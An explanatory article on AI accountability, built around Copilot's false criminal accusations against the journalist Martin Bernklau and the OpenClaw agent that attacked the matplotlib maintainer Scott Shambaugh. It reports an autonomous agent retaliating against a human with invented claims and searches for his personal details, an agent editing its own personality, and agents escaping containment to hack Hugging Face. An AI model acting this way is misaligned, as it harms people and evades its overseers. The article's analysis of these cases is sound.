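# Accountability and correction when an AI system errs and no one can be blamed or fixed

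## What it means to answer for an error and to correct one

AI accountability is the part of AI governance concerned with who must answer when an AI system produces something false or harmful. It is tied to the more technical question of whether anyone can correct the system afterwards. With an ordinary product, the two usually go together, because an engineer who finds the faulty part can tell what to replace and who made the mistake. This connection is weaker for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody writes the individual sentences they produce, and the developer may find nothing inside the model that corresponds to a false one.

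Both problems came up in the case of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Copilot, to see how it would present his articles. According to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024), the answers described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on widows, which were the crimes and histories of defendants he had written about. Alugha's transcript of a German television report adds that Copilot gave his address, telephone number and directions to his home. When he asked whether he was really the convicted father it had described, Copilot answered that he was, and that it was unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family. He described his reaction as "a mixture of shock, horror,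 and disbelieving laughter".

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the Tübingen prosecutors declined to bring charges because, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, the author of the accusations was not a real person. The Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, which promised to delete the false content. The content disappeared but returned three days later. Bernklau hired a lawyer and went public, then found that Copilot would no longer produce anything about him. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, identify the remedy as an output filter that blocked his name. Such a filter, or blocklist, stops a system from outputting certain content but leaves the model unchanged.

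Accounts differ on whether Microsoft wrote the correction that followed. The computer scientist Simon Thorne reports in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that by late September Microsoft had set up an automatic reply explaining the error and clearing Bernklau. The Decoder's reporter got a similar answer but traced it to news coverage of the affair, which Copilot had apparently picked up from the web. Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed, according to Ibrahim's *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (2026).

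### Accountability, blame and liability

In everyday use, "accountability" often means little more than behaving well. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is whoever can call for an account of that conduct, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but AI researchers have since adopted his definition.

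Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the last element, possible consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because without them an actor only hands over information and has nothing at stake in how the forum receives it. The consequences need only be possible, so a forum that never imposes a penalty can still hold an actor to account. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to punish anyone, and because a ruined public image can hurt as much as a fine. Transparency alone is not accountability on this definition, because an organisation can publish everything it has without anybody in particular examining it.

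By this test, there was some accountability in Bernklau's case. Microsoft was an identifiable actor, and the data protection office was a forum that got a response from it. The other elements of the relationship were weak. Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated and taken "appropriate and immediate action", which does not explain what went wrong. When the broadcaster asked, the company pointed to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. Bernklau told The Register that the office's success was only short-term.

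Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that the chatbot itself cannot be the actor, since nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. They also argue that some arrangements leave no one who can fill that role, and that accountability is then impossible until the arrangement changes. They apply this to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision). One OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and no one could identify the person running it. The Bernklau case is much easier in this respect because Copilot had a well-known company behind it.

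Blame, by contrast, is a moral judgement on a person for what they did, and it depends on what they knew, intended and could control. om.co's *Human error is ok machine madness is a no no why* (2026) treats intention as the requirement for blame, which machines lack. That is a bit too strong, since we blame a driver who hits someone while looking at a phone, though the driver meant no harm. But even if carelessness is enough, it is hard to find the right person to blame in Bernklau's case. No engineer at Microsoft meant to call him a criminal, and probably none had heard of him. One could still ask whether someone was careless in releasing a product that did this, and the prosecutors' stated reason, that the accusations had no human author, does not address that. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm where no one meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

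Liability is a legal status that allows a court to order the liable party to pay or to stop doing something. Some liability rules require proof of fault, which keeps them close to blame. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a false ChatGPT output about him. He lost partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains. Other rules make whoever runs the system liable. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries, even though no human had written them.

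Blame, liability and the duty to explain can occur in any combination. A company can owe damages when nobody in it did anything blameworthy. It can also escape liability and still have to explain itself to a regulator. So the prosecutors' finding that no real person wrote the accusations bears on the criminal guilt of an author, but leaves open whether Microsoft should answer for running the system.

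### How a language model comes to produce a false sentence

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Large models have billions of weights.

The main stage of training is *pre-training*. The weights start out random. A training program runs the model on text from an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, and at each point compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. It scores the prediction by the quantity

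−log p(actual next token | text so far),

which is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability and large when it did not. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the cost, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Much of what the model picks up this way is true, because much of the text is true. But the score measures only how well the model predicted the text, and truth does not enter into it separately.

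A freshly pre-trained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it, adjusting the same weights again by training on a smaller body of material, such as example conversations and human ratings of its answers. Developers can also influence accuracy at this stage. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily, or training the model to decline questions about people who are not famous.

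After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. *The Future of Everything Is Lies*, a critical essay on the technology, points out that models generally do not learn over time. A chatbot appears to remember an earlier remark because the software feeds the whole conversation back in at every turn. If Bernklau had told Copilot it was wrong, his message could have changed the rest of that conversation, but it would not by itself have changed the weights.

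The software writes an answer by *sampling*. It picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose that after "Martin Bernklau is a" the model gave "journalist" a probability of 0.70 and "convicted" a probability of 0.02 (these numbers are invented). One answer in fifty would then continue with "convicted", and the most probable next words would be details that follow that word in news reports, such as an offence, an age or a confession. A model can therefore produce a detailed false story that nobody ever wrote down. Sampling also explains some of the variation between answers. When The Register's reporter asked Copilot for his own articles, he first got a list of invented headlines and later, from the same query, links to real articles.

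*Hallucination* is the usual word for fluent output that is false or has no basis, but researchers define it differently. Some count any factual error. Others count only output that conflicts with the training data or the text given to the model, which would exclude a fact that has merely gone out of date. Magnussen and Böhme classify the Bernklau output more precisely as an error of *role*, because the crimes were real but the model presented the reporter as the perpetrator. They list a similar output that presented Brian Hood, the whistleblower in an Australian bribery scandal, as one of the criminals convicted in it.

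Thorne's explanation for the error is that Bernklau's name appeared for years alongside words about abuse and fraud, so those words became likely to follow it. That is plausible, but Thorne infers it from how such models generally work, and he says only that the articles were "presumably" in the training data. Copilot also uses Bing search results, so the model may instead have received one of Bernklau's articles and mixed up who had done what. The links Copilot gave do little to settle this, since most of those The Decoder's reporter saw had nothing to do with Bernklau, and one was a video of a footballer singing the national anthem. Magnussen and Böhme ask researchers to distinguish the model's errors from those of the system around it, but outsiders cannot easily do so here.

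Errors of this kind have become rarer since 2024. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release about an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists hallucinations among the failures that are now less common. They still occur, and a lower rate does little for a person affected by one.

### Three things "correcting" can mean

When a newspaper libels someone, it can print a correction and amend the article, because there is one false text and the editors know where it is. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a request to correct an error could mean any of three different things.

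The most modest correction is *replacing an output*. Someone gets a true answer in place of a false one, either because the chatbot revises its reply in the same conversation or because the operator attaches a prepared reply to a particular question. This is easy to check by reading the new answer, but the system may still give a false one when the next person asks in different words.

*Changing a recurring behaviour* is harder, because the system has to stop producing the falsehood however people ask, and keep to that over time. No single answer can confirm this. If a false claim turns up in one answer out of 200, a tester who asks 50 times has about a 78 percent chance of never seeing it. Three days without the accusations were therefore poor evidence that Microsoft had fixed anything. A fix can also affect other answers. Blocking Bernklau's name stopped the accusations but also removed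 true information about him, and Magnussen and Böhme point out that readers and possible employers might then fail to find a journalist's work.

*Removing the cause* means changing whatever makes the system produce the error, whether that is in the weights, the training data or the way the software uses search results. The name filter did not do this. When Bernklau tested Copilot with the name of a criminal judge he knew in Tübingen, it named the judge as the perpetrator in a case the judge had decided a few weeks earlier. One informal test does not establish how common the error was, but it suggests that Copilot still tended to confuse people who work in courts with the people on trial there.

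People often disagree about whether AI errors can be corrected because they have different items on this list in mind. An operator who has installed a filter can truthfully report that the false statement no longer appears. The person the statement was about may have wanted the system to describe him accurately, and European data protection law gives him some right to demand that. A computer scientist may deny that anyone has corrected the model.

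### From one error to a case against using the system

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint similar to Bernklau's against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birthday for a public figure. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Hit By Austrian Complaint Over ChatGPT ‘False Data’* reports that OpenAI had told noyb it could not correct the data. The company also could not say where the information came from, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). OpenAI could filter the data, but heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports its position that a filter would affect everything about the person, not just the false part. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, concluded that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate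 data about individuals".

De Graaf's conclusion covers personal data. The broader argument applies the same reasoning to any use where errors matter, and it has four steps:

1. No one can locate the fault. The false output comes from a vast number of weights acting together, and none of them contains the false statement.
2. No one can confine a repair to the fault, or confirm that it worked. Steps 1 and 2 together are the *uncorrectability claim*.
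3. No person fits the blame. Nobody wrote the output, intended it or foresaw it.
4. Therefore no one should use such a system where errors matter.

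## How blame disperses among many contributors

Step 3 in the case against using these systems was that no one can fairly be blamed when one of them errs. That may be true because nobody did anything wrong, or it may only seem true because the way companies build and sell the system makes the person at fault hard to find. The two cases need different remedies, so it helps to examine the people behind a single error.

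### Who contributed to one false answer

Many people contributed to Copilot's answer about Martin Bernklau. Newspapers published his court reports. Others copied those reports into collections of training text or into Bing's search index. OpenAI trained the models that Copilot ran on, and Microsoft connected them to Bing, wrote their standing instructions and released the product. Bernklau himself then typed in his name and a town.

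The newspapers knew the articles were accurate and had little control over how others would later use them. The people who assembled the training text could choose which websites to include, but they had no reason to leave out an accurate court report. Bernklau wrote some of the source text himself, so helping to cause an error is clearly not enough to make someone blameworthy.

OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, knew that language models make false statements about real people, though nobody at either company could have predicted the sentence about Bernklau. OpenAI could influence how often such statements occurred through training. Microsoft could have set Copilot to decline questions about whether a private person had committed crimes, and after Bernklau's complaint it knew about his case in particular. Some products also use search or other tools from an outside firm, which typically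 sees the query but not the chatbot's final answer. The user can check an answer before repeating it but has little control over what the chatbot produces.

Whether anyone is blameworthy depends a lot on what they have to foresee. If they have to foresee the particular sentence, nobody is blameworthy until the first complaint arrives. If foreseeing the kind of error is enough, both companies could be at fault from the start, depending on what precautions they took. In most trades, foreseeing the kind of error is enough. People blame a restaurant with a broken refrigerator even though it cannot tell which customer will fall ill.

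### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. She had in mind cases like the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Nguyen and colleagues find that researchers still build on her four barriers.

Responsibility is hard to assign when many people contributed to an outcome, a difficulty known as the problem of *many hands*. A person is usually blamed for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. When a large team builds something, the case against each member may be weak even if the team as a whole did badly. Blame is also harder to assign if programmers regard bugs as unavoidable, because a harmful error then looks like bad luck and nobody asks whether more testing would have caught it. People also blame the computer, which ends the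 search for a human cause too early. Finally, software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them in the licence.

All four barriers to accountability appear in the Bernklau case. There were many contributors. The word "hallucination" now excuses errors partly as "bug" did in 1996, by making a false accusation sound like a natural property of the technology. Prosecutors found that the accusations had no human author, and Microsoft pointed to its terms of use. But people could change each of these arrangements and habits. A company can name someone who answers for false statements about individuals, and a legislature can make such disclaimers unenforceable.

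### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias makes a stronger claim, that with some machines nobody has the control that blame requires. The paper starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives on that basis. With ordinary machines, it is clear who is responsible. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the consequences by using it as described. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

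A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this division. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, and that nobody could have predicted them. Mistakes are also part of how a system learns by trial and error, so an error doesn't necessarily mean that the programmer did a poor job. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

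Only part of this carries over to a chatbot. The weights of a deployed language model normally stay fixed, so a company can test the same model that the public will use, which the elevator's manufacturer could not do. But language models, like the neural networks Matthias describes, contain no list of what they have learned, so developers have to infer it from behaviour. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. This is a large concession, because people who blame a chatbot company usually have in mind its decision to release the product in its current state, and the company had full control over that decision.

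Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps. They distinguish:

- a *culpability gap*, where something goes wrong and nobody can fairly take the blame
- a *moral accountability gap*, where people cannot explain their own actions to each other, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis
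- a *public accountability gap*, where citizens cannot get an explanation for an official decision, for instance because a private contractor's software shaped it
- an *active responsibility gap*, where the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate a culpability gap with a crash involving an automated car. The contributors include a driver, a car maker, two software companies, a standards body, a traffic authority and all the other drivers whose data trained the system. Several may have done something wrong, but each may have a legitimate excuse because none could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations produced similar gaps long before machine learning, though opaque software adds to them. They worry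 that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that victims will go without compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat, a concern John Danaher also raises in his work on the "retribution gap".

The distinction is useful because one kind of gap can occur without another. In Bernklau's case, it is debatable whether anyone at Microsoft was culpable, but the company's failure to explain the error left an accountability gap that had little to do with how neural networks learn.

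Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. In her account, a human who is close to an automated system but has limited control over it, such as a pilot or a safety driver, takes the blame for its failure, while the technology and its makers keep their reputation. This can happen because the human is visible and formally in charge. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related condition, *nominal responsibility*, in which an organisation makes someone responsible on paper without giving them the authority to intervene. An employee who has to approve hundreds of AI-drafted letters a day would probably be in this position.

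Dan Davies's term *accountability sink* describes the opposite result, in which no one is identifiably answerable because a structure, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, absorbs complaints. Suppose a bank clerk tells a customer that the software has refused her loan. The clerk cannot overrule it, the manager who bought it did not decide her case, and the vendor has no dealings with her. No one answers her complaint, even though the bank chose this arrangement. The same organisation can contain both a crumple zone and a sink, since a company that has made itself hard to question may still find it convenient to dismiss a junior employee.

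### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The OpenClaw incident from the previous section is a better candidate for a true responsibility gap than the Bernklau case. The agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had received so much poor AI-written code that it had begun to require a human who understood each proposed change. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the account MJ Rathbun submitted a performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

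The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and attributed his rejection of the code to prejudice and insecurity. According to his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent had gone through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh could not report the agent to a central operator because OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers, with a mixture of commercial and open models.

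Shambaugh then tried to find out how much a human had been involved. The Shamblog's follow-up, *Forensics and More Fallout*, describes activity logs in which the account worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. Such continuous activity rules out a person typing everything by hand, but someone could still have sent an instruction at the right moment.

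Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *The Operator Came Forward* reproduces much of the statement. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, and they switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and that their only reaction to the criticism was to tell the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left it running for another six days.

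The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit its own personality over time, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thought the file was surprisingly tame, and nobody had needed the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training to make the agent act as it did.

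Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 percent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are rough personal estimates, but they let us consider who would be to blame in each case. In the two less likely scenarios, a person deliberately published or approved an attack, which is ordinary wrongdoing. In the most likely one, the operator gave an agent a combative personality (or let it develop one), a blog and almost no supervision, and did not turn it off after learning what it had done, which looks like negligence. Bad luck may have played some part in how the personality file evolved, but the operator could have read it at any time.

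In Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview from March 2026, Shambaugh said that the operator was still anonymous. To identify them, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then subpoena the email provider, and even that might not work. Shambaugh also did not think the post was libellous, so it is unclear whether a court would have helped. Nguyen and colleagues write that the operator remained unidentifiable "for over a week", which if anything understates the time, since the operator's statement was anonymous.

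Two comparisons support the view that anonymity mattered more than autonomy. A reporter at Ars Technica used AI while covering the story and ended up attributing fabricated quotations to Shambaugh. The publication admitted the error and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. The Shamblog calls this an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to be angry with. Later that year, rogue OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). His remark imposed no consequences on OpenAI, but he could easily name someone to hold responsible.

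### Twenty questions about OpenClaw

Nguyen and colleagues use the same incident to support their more pessimistic view that some arrangements make accountability impossible. To identify these arrangements, they searched an academic database for work on AI and unaccountability and got 472 results. After screening these and following up citations, they analysed 15 papers closely. They also reused 27 interviews from another project: 13 with technical professionals, seven with legal experts and seven with people working on the social side of AI.

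They derived 20 conditions in nine categories from this material. Some concern the number of contributors, such as responsibility that spreads across several companies or an agent that creates further agents. Others concern opacity, unclear law, commercial pressure or the habit of shifting blame to users. Two came up only in the interviews, not in the academic papers. One is that many practitioners have no contact with the standards for their own work.

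They also looked for links between the categories and kept eight, each supported by at least three passages. Commercial secrecy, for example, makes a system harder to understand and therefore harder to supervise. These links give a more realistic picture than Nissenbaum's separate barriers, although three passages is a fairly low threshold and a single researcher coded all the interviews.

They turned each condition into a question and applied the resulting checklist to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the system's judgement, people arguing that it was too complex to govern, and pressure for profit. One condition they did find was a chain of software developers, model providers, plugin authors, platforms and operators, linked by a licence that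 disclaims all liability.

The number 17 is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues did not apply the checklist to any other system. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system and that this may have raised the count. Some conditions would hold for almost any product built on a language model, including Copilot: the model is neither a legal nor a natural person, cannot learn from punishment and cannot be fully explained. Hundreds of contributors and a licence without liability are normal in open-source software, much of which causes no accountability crisis. Applying the checklist to a bank's credit-scoring model or a medical device would make the number easier to interpret.

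Their claim that accountability can be impossible "regardless of effort" is also narrower than it sounds, since many of these arrangements can change. They say that an organisation can often deal with responsibility spread among its own staff by assigning it clearly, and that new liability rules could deal with other conditions. No reform can make the machine able to suffer consequences, but that matters only if someone tries to hold the machine itself accountable. One of their interviewees suggested holding the owner accountable instead, just as someone bitten by a dog sues its owner.

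### An impossibility theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) tries to prove mathematically that responsibility sometimes cannot be assigned to anyone. Its model consists of humans and AI agents, with an arrow from A to B whenever A's output affects what B does. A *mixed cycle* is a loop of arrows that includes at least one human and at least one AI agent. For example, an AI system recommends a treatment, a doctor acts on it and updates the patient's record, and the system reads the record before making its next recommendation. C_min is the smallest mixed cycle in the model, and |C_min| is the number of humans and AI agents in it.

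One measure of an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest such product among the AI agents in mixed cycles.

An accountability framework, in this model, gives each participant a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga require it to satisfy four axioms:

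1. *Attributability*: only participants whose actions had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
2. *Foreseeability*: nobody's share is larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant's share reaches some fixed minimum above zero.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The proof considers a type of outcome that only the members of the smallest mixed cycle can affect. By attributability, nobody outside the cycle can receive a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga then argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each member's predictions depend on AI behaviour that is partly hidden from them. By foreseeability, each share is therefore at most 1 − Λ, and all the shares together come to at most

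|C_min| × (1 − Λ).

Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|, a threshold called the accountability horizon. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

Suppose Λ is 0.7. For a cycle of one person and one AI agent, |C_min| is 2 and the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the system is above it. Each participant can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. Adding a second AI agent to the cycle raises |C_min| to 3 and the threshold to about 0.67. The three shares can now total 0.9, leaving 0.1 unassigned. With four participants, the threshold is 0.75 and all of the responsibility can be assigned. The theorem is about limited foresight, and in this model responsibility becomes easier to assign as more participants join the cycle, which is the reverse of the problem of many hands.

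Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five humans and five AI agents. No system below the threshold had unassigned responsibility, and every system above it with a mixed cycle had some. This result was guaranteed because their program calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's formula. They say the simulations check the model's internal consistency and do not test it on real systems. They also worked through examples of a hospital and a trading firm with mixed cycles, using made-up autonomy figures, and both fell below the threshold.

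One weak point in the proof is the claim that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive this from each member's limited information about what the AI agents will do. But a person can sometimes predict a type of outcome without that information, because outcomes of that type are common. The operator of a chatbot with millions of users can be almost certain that it will say something false about somebody this week, without knowing how the model will arrive at any particular answer. The axioms concern types of outcome, so this kind of knowledge should count, and it can raise foresight well above the limit in the proof.

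The foreseeability axiom is a more basic problem. A drunk driver might have one chance in a thousand of killing someone on a given trip. If he kills someone, under the axiom he can bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility, so completeness fails even for an ordinary road accident with no AI involved. Most people treat foreseeability as a condition for blame, so someone who ignored a serious risk can be fully responsible even though the harm was unlikely. The axiom also gives people a reason to supervise less. If Λ for MJ Rathbun was 0.81 (an invented figure), its operator could bear at most 19 percent of the responsibility for the attack. Checking posts before publication would have reduced the agent's autonomy and so raised the operator's maximum share.

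Existing institutions already do without some of these axioms. Strict liability makes a party liable for harm without proof of fault, and joint liability can make each of several parties liable for all of it. Institutions do not always require completeness either. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. People have long accepted unassigned responsibility for accidents that were nobody's fault, though Tibebu and Shemtaga regard it as a failure of governance. It would be a failure if someone had been careless and was not held responsible.

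They present the theorem as a limit on "single-locus" accountability. Despite the name, their framework allows responsibility to be split among individuals, but it excludes responsibility held by a group as a group. They concede that allowing group responsibility would change the result. If the group's combined foresight sets the limit, the impossibility remains but begins at a higher level of autonomy. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, they say the impossibility "dissolves entirely". Excluding group responsibility is a serious limitation in practice, because people want to hold companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI accountable, and every participant in the model is either a human being or an algorithm.

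### Those who deny or shrink the gap

Some philosophers think the responsibility gap is less of a problem than Matthias believed, and Peter Königs questions whether it is a problem at all. Tibebu and Shemtaga class him as a *deflationist*, someone who thinks existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. This reply addresses the culpability gap. If victims receive compensation and companies still have reasons to be careful, it may not matter much that some harms have no culprit. But the reply depends on how well the institutions work, and they did little for Bernklau. It also leaves the other gaps open, since a citizen can be compensated without learning why an agency refused her application. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly complain that earlier deflationists underestimate the loss of moral and political accountability among the designers of these systems.

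Daniel Tigard focuses on what should happen next rather than on the past, an approach Tibebu and Shemtaga describe as *corrective responsibility*. A company that could not have predicted an error can still have a duty to correct it once it knows. This mainly closes the active responsibility gap, because it gives someone a task that does not depend on guilt. It would also have been reasonable to demand this of Rathbun's operator, who had six days to shut the agent down. But a duty to correct an error assumes that correction is possible, so for a language model, Tigard's reply depends on how well developers can repair it.

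Trystan Goetze proposes that the people who build a system should take responsibility on its behalf, as parents do when their child breaks a neighbour's window. The parents may have done nothing wrong, but they are so closely connected to the child that they ought to apologise and offer to pay. Goetze calls this bond *moral entanglement*. Taking responsibility helps with the moral accountability gap, because the victim gets someone who will explain and make amends. The culpability gap remains, since taking responsibility is not an admission of fault. With a large team, it is also still unclear which engineers should come forward.

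Tigard's and Goetze's proposals both need a person whom others can find or who is willing to come forward. Rathbun's operator eventually came forward, but anonymously and with what The Shamblog calls "a half-hearted apology". Shambaugh's more practical proposals would make operators liable for their agents, let others trace an agent to its owner, and require platforms to enforce these rules.

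## Fixing software and forgiving persons

Rathbun's operator gave only a half-hearted apology for the attack on Scott Shambaugh. A chatbot could have written a more gracious apology, but it would arguably have been worth even less. People normally respond to errors by repairing the faulty thing or forgiving the person at fault. Neither response suits a language model well, which is a large part of why its errors seem so hard to deal with.

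### What a repair needs

Suppose a restaurant's booking program shows the wrong time to customers in another time zone. A programmer can fix this without considering whether the program is sorry. They reproduce the error, find the line that skips the conversion, change it and test the program again. The next release brings the change to every customer, and the error does not return unless someone alters that line.

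This repair worked because someone could find the cause of the error and because the change lasted. A company that can't find the cause can still replace the whole program, though the new one may have faults of its own.

### What forgiveness needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes forgiveness as a relation between a wrongdoer and the person they wronged, though philosophers disagree about much else about it. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson began with how much people care about each other's intentions. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. In Strawson's account, a person who asks for forgiveness admits that their attitude deserved resentment and renounces that attitude. The person who forgives accepts this and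 gives up the resentment.

Some excuses, such as that the person didn't know or that somebody pushed him, make resentment inappropriate without changing how we see him. Other pleas do change it, such as that he is only a small child or is severely deranged. People then tend to leave what Strawson called the *participant attitude*, in which they argue with someone, resent him and forgive him. They move towards the *objective attitude*, which treats him as someone to manage, cure, train or perhaps just avoid. The objective attitude can include fear or pity, but not resentment or forgiveness.

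Pamela Hieronymi asks how a victim can give up resentment without making light of the wrong. In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001), she argues that a forgiver must hold on to three judgements:

- the act was a serious wrong
- the wrongdoer is someone from whom we can expect better
- the victim has a claim to better treatment.

A victim who drops one of these is not forgiving the wrongdoer. If she tells herself that she can't expect any better of him, for example, she only lowers her opinion of him. Taking a pill that removed her anger wouldn't be forgiveness either, because forgiveness involves a change in how the victim sees what happened.

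Hieronymi's solution is to treat resentment as a protest. If nobody acknowledges that a past act was wrong, the act continues to imply that people may treat the victim this way, and resentment is the victim's protest against that implication. A sincere apology can end the protest without the victim giving up any of the three judgements, because the person who did the act now rejects it too. Hieronymi adds that you can forgive someone without trusting them not to do it again, as long as you believe they don't currently intend to. The forgiver also agrees to absorb whatever damage remains.

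Brookes, in *Moral Grounds for Forgiveness*, holds that forgiveness is appropriate only after genuine remorse and a sincere apology, with compensation and changed behaviour where these are called for. Hieronymi, however, leaves open whether a victim could forgive an unrepentant offender if the community firmly recognised the wrong. But both views apply only to offenders who are capable of doing wrong.

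In a passage of *The Human Condition* (1958) that Plough's *The Faculty of Forgiving* (2023) reprints, Hannah Arendt describes forgiveness as the remedy for the fact that people cannot undo what they have done, often without knowing what they were doing. Promises are the remedy for an unpredictable future. She thought that both depend on other people, since nobody can forgive himself or be bound by a promise made only to himself. With software, a developer can restore an earlier version of a model but can't undo what the model has already told people, so somebody still has to live with the consequences.

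### A chatbot that apologises and repeats the error

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional user, Alice, who asks a chatbot for research on mindfulness and receives a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Could Alice forgive the chatbot if it apologised, promised to be more careful, and then invented another article when she opened a new conversation the next day?

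Alice would need a wrongdoer to forgive. Hieronymi argues that an act can insult someone because it reveals how the person who did it regards them, which is why we don't resent accidents. The invented reference reveals no opinion of Alice. Bernklau's case feels different because Copilot's words were an accusation, but there too nobody held the opinion that the words expressed.

A wrongdoer must also have been able to do otherwise. The chatbot literally could have, since the software picks tokens at random and another run might have produced a real article. But this randomness gives the chatbot no more control over its answer than a die has over how it lands. The lack of control is less certain for language models in general than for sampling, because philosophers dispute whether models have anything like beliefs and intentions.

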